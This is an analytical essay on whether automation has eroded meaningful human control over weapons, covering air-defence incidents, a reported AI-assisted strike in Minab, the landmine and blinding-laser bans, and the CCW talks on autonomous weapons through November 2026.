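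One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir saw no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

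These explanations are compatible. Outdated intelligence could have put the school on a target list, and over-reliance on the software could be why nobody removed it. But without the findings, the strike is not yet good evidence of automation bias.

### Do states regard reduced control as appropriate?

The best evidence again comes from the Patriot. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defence systems of this kind use lethal force. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, says that in practice little more than a "warm body" at the console satisfies this requirement. The written standard stayed the same, but less human control came to satisfy it. Bode and Watts also point out that states have continued to automate air defence even though experts have long known about the operators' problems.

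Some public statements suggest approval too. CORDIS reports that some states at the UN talks in Geneva have described their use of existing systems as "best practices". Even Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that two air defence systems, the Phalanx and Iron Dome, seemed to operate within meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits, fire at munitions and not people, and let a human override them. So someone can accept a few seconds' supervision over a gun that shoots down missiles without accepting it for a drone that hunts soldiers. Other states in Geneva said that existing systems were a separate matter because they have human operators, which suggests that those states did not think control had been lost.

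Armed forces have also sometimes responded to failures by restoring human control. After the 2003 shootings, Patriot crews needed specific approval from an Air Force authority before they could fire, even though this made the system much less useful against fast ballistic missiles. The US Navy spent seven years on research after the Vincennes disaster and redesigned parts of the Aegis display. In 2023 Bode and Watts themselves wrote that direct human control over attacks by loitering munitions was still a widely accepted principle. States may still believe in that principle while tolerating a weak version of it in practice, but they may do so because they see no other way to stop a fast missile, not because they think it is right.

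To show that reduced control has become an international norm, researchers would need evidence from several armies, with more cases like the Tornado inquiry, which excused the crew because they had followed procedure. Training records might show that operators lose marks for taking too long to check a target, or officers who know a system's weaknesses might say in interviews that a few seconds' supervision is all the job properly requires. If the Pentagon finds that officers approved the Minab target without checking how old the intelligence was, and excuses them because this was normal procedure, that would be much stronger evidence of a norm than a list of what weapons can do. If it punishes them for failing to check, that would be evidence against a norm.

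## What does the argument imply for the campaigns against autonomous weapons?

Bode and Huelss gave campaigners little direct advice in 2018. They warned that established practice may hinder a binding agreement, and they called for close monitoring of that practice. Their argument has other consequences for a campaign, which they left mostly implicit.

One implication is that a "pre-emptive" ban comes late, because armies have spent decades getting used to machines that pick targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, no longer treats autonomous weapons as a future problem. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls them "already a reality".

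A ban on automatic air defence would have to undo an established practice, while a ban on drones that choose people to attack could still come before most armies use them routinely. Activists say that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armies have not yet widely deployed drones that do this.

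Bode and Huelss's complaint that the Terminator image distracts governments from simpler weapons is less fair now than when they made it. Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018) defined killer robots in the conditional, as weapons that "would select and attack targets". The campaign's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine and cites reports linking military AI to civilian harm in Iran and Gaza.

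A campaign could win a treaty and still fail to strengthen human control over weapons. Diplomats who need everyone's agreement will look for a definition of human control that existing weapons already satisfy. If a few seconds' supervision counts as control, a treaty that requires "human control" without further detail could write that lowered standard into law. Even a vague requirement might help a little, because governments would have to explain how their weapons met it.

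### Lasers and landmines

In 2020 the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with two earlier campaigns that had won weapons bans.

The first campaign was against blinding lasers. A laser that destroys a tank's optical sensors can also blind the crew, and by the 1990s roughly 30 countries had shown interest in military lasers. Sweden and Switzerland began seeking a ban in 1986. The ICRC took up the cause in 1989 and relied on meetings of technical, medical and legal experts instead of public shaming. Most people can imagine going blind, so the message was simple. The United States dropped its opposition, and in October 1995 states adopted the ban as a protocol to the CCW, before armies were regularly using the weapons in battle.

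The ban on blinding lasers appeals to campaigners as a precedent because it was preventive and came out of the same forum that has discussed autonomous weapons. But it was narrow. The United States insisted that it cover only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and armies kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. An army that gave up autonomous targeting would lose much more, including the ability to attack when an enemy jams its radio links. Armies had also developed little practice with blinding lasers, so the ban doesn't show that a treaty can change an established routine.

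Landmines are a better test. Critics in the nineteenth century called them barbarous and cowardly, but armies gradually accepted them as a legal and useful way to protect borders and positions. In Bode and Huelss's terms, laying them had become a procedural norm. From the early 1990s, campaigners used data from field hospitals to show how many people mines maimed, and they presented survivors and photographs of their injuries to the public. They also cited studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of wars.

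A CCW review conference in the mid-1990s produced only weak restrictions on mines. Canada then led talks outside the UN, where decisions needed only a two-thirds majority and only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the text. States signed a comprehensive ban in December 1997, after 14 months. Rosert and Sauer credit it with almost ending the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines, and with restraining even some countries that never joined. A campaign can therefore overturn a practice that armies have long regarded as proper.

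Such a victory may not be permanent. Russia, which never joined the treaty, has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave formal notice that they were leaving, citing the threat from Russia. About 160 states stayed in, so the norm has not collapsed. But the states that left were those that most feared an invasion, and fear of a stronger enemy is also one of the main reasons to want autonomous weapons.

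### Why autonomy is harder to stigmatise

Rosert and Sauer thought the campaign was following the landmine model too closely. A landmine is a recognisable object, but autonomy is a function that an army can add to many kinds of weapon, so an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely controlled one. Mines tear off limbs and lasers blind, but autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury. An autonomous drone's victims have the same wounds as any other drone's, and in 2020 campaigners had no photographs of such victims to show. The phrase "killer robots" is memorable but sounds like science fiction, which opponents of a ban used to dismiss the talks as premature.

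The legal case is also less clear. Campaigners have argued that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, but better sensors and software may weaken that argument. Even critics of autonomous weapons accept that armies could use some of them lawfully.

Rosert and Sauer therefore recommended arguing that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also advised campaigners to seek a duty to keep human control over the use of force rather than a ban, because nobody has managed to define the category of weapon a ban would cover. They wanted states to contest the CCW's consensus rule, which is a tradition and not a requirement of the convention. They thought it was too early to leave the CCW, since there was little support and no influential government had taken the lead.

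The dignity argument suits the problem that Bode and Huelss describe, because an army cannot rebut the argument by showing that a procedure is efficient. The argument is much weaker against a gun that shoots down missiles, so it best supports a ban on weapons that target people.

A duty of human control is riskier. Governments can escape it by lowering what counts as control, though they can also escape a category ban by defining the category so that it doesn't cover their weapons, as Britain risked doing with its 2017 doctrine. To stop them from lowering the standard of control, a treaty would have to specify such things as how well operators must understand a system, how large an area it may search and for how long.

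### The talks from 2018 to 2026

The consensus rule has slowed the talks throughout. In November 2018 states agreed to continue them for another year, but with less time. Stop Killer Robots complained that the talks had "no clear objective". In December 2021 the CCW's Sixth Review Conference failed to start negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2021) said Russia, India, Israel and the United States were the main countries blocking progress at an expert meeting the week before. Bode and Huelss had listed three of those four as leading developers.

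By 2023 the campaign had lost patience with the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* urged states to use other institutions that could make progress. That November, however, the CCW's members gave their expert group a more purposeful mandate to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair began drafting and revising a text in 2024.

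Support for the draft grew quickly. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), published by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring arm, found that 46 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the draft at the end of 2025. By 4 September 2026, 76 states did, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. It also counted 130 states that had at some time expressed general support for a legally binding instrument, though not necessarily for this draft.

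The expert group adopted its final report on 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the report says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts. The final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law, which leaves out human rights law.

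Several of these cuts matter particularly if Bode and Huelss are right. Engineers set target profiles during design. An operator needs predictability and explainability to supervise a weapon knowledgeably, and without them "human control" could describe someone who watches a screen and trusts the machine. The deleted ethical language might have supported the dignity argument that Rosert and Sauer favoured.

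The report shows how a treaty could require human control while leaving out the words that would make the requirement strict. It does not show that practice had silently changed what the negotiators believed. Russia and the United States openly demanded the changes, and a wish to protect their weapons programmes would explain their demands equally well.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations that would produce a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee at the next review conference, suggested allowing until 2028, with 15 days of negotiations each year. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution on autonomous weapons, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

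The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda that day. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published its own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A legally binding instrument may prohibit some autonomous weapons and only restrict others, so the figure does not measure support for banning all of them.

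Løvold (2026) followed the mandate from draft to draft in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and suggested that the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

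States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by 3:30. The conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had refused the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He said the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states could allow but regulate.

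The decision keeps a binding agreement possible but does not guarantee one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. The ICRC (2026) said the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The proposed emphasis on codifying existing law may matter as much to Bode and Huelss's argument as the delay does. An instrument that mainly clarified existing law would have to rely on current interpretations of it, which armed forces help to create when they use weapons. Two more years give them time to create more. But Russia kept delegates up all night by resisting a single verb, which suggests that governments expect written rules to constrain them. Russia would have had less reason to resist if practice had already made such rules harmless.

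### What the campaign wants now

Stop Killer Robots said the "watered-down mandate" did not set out a clear path to a legally binding instrument. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay put civilians at risk while armies were already deploying the technology. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch also called the outcome disappointing.

In August, Stop Killer Robots had called for states to start negotiating a legal instrument before the end of 2026 and finish within a year. It wanted the instrument to secure meaningful human control and to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, a prohibition the expert group's text did not include. The campaign also warned that the talks' growing focus on compliance with existing law might draw attention away from the broader importance of human control. This warning is close to the danger implied by Bode and Huelss's argument.

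The campaign says starting negotiations matters more than the choice of forum. One possible route is Article 8 of the CCW itself. If a state proposes a new protocol and a majority of the members agree (currently at least 65), the UN secretary-general must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 members that had endorsed the expert group's text would be enough, but endorsing a text is easier than voting to proceed over the objections of Russia and the United States. The campaign's paper also does not explain how the conference would make decisions.

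Human Rights Watch has long favoured going further. After the 2021 conference, it pointed to the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons as models for negotiations in a separate process or under the General Assembly (Human Rights Watch 2021). Løvold now argues that states will have to seek binding rules outside the CCW.

### A treaty elsewhere, or better military practice?

Bode and Huelss reached a similar view in a 2023 article with three colleagues that compared Chinese, Russian and American practices. They argued that the world needs legal rules on autonomous weapons because state practice will otherwise keep shaping the norms of warfare. But the three powers want such different things that a consensus forum is unlikely to produce those rules. Russia maintains that existing law is sufficient. The United States prefers non-binding commitments, and China has supported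 a ban but defines the prohibited weapons so narrowly that hardly any would qualify. Bode and her colleagues concluded that progress depends on one or more states being willing to lead a process outside the CCW.

Such leaders are easier to identify now than when Rosert and Sauer wrote in 2020. The seven countries that proposed negotiations in October 2026 come from several regions and could start a process of their own. But none of them is a leading developer of autonomous weapons, so their treaty would have to influence those developers indirectly. It could do this by making autonomous attacks on people embarrassing, or by persuading the developers' allies and suppliers to refuse to take part. The landmine treaty had some success this way, but landmines were much easier to stigmatise.

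Bode's group is also trying to change military practice directly. Its AutoPractices project is developing a toolkit to help armed forces preserve real human judgment when they use AI to support decisions. The toolkit would have to address the problems described in Bode's 2025 policy note. An army could, for example, allow more time to check a target, or train analysts to look for reasons to reject the software's proposals.

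This work could complement a treaty. A duty of human control needs procedures to put it into effect, and negotiators could copy those that work. Officers whose governments refuse to sign any agreement could also use a toolkit, and they could do so now, whereas the Geneva process runs until 2028.

The toolkit could also compete with a treaty. Governments that oppose binding rules can cite good practice as proof that such rules are unnecessary, and some states in Geneva have already presented their existing systems this way. An army can drop a voluntary procedure when it becomes inconvenient, without telling anyone. The toolkit is more likely to help a treaty if armed forces publish the procedures they adopt and let outsiders check whether they follow them. Other governments could then turn the best procedures into obligations, and campaigners could object to the rest before they became routine.
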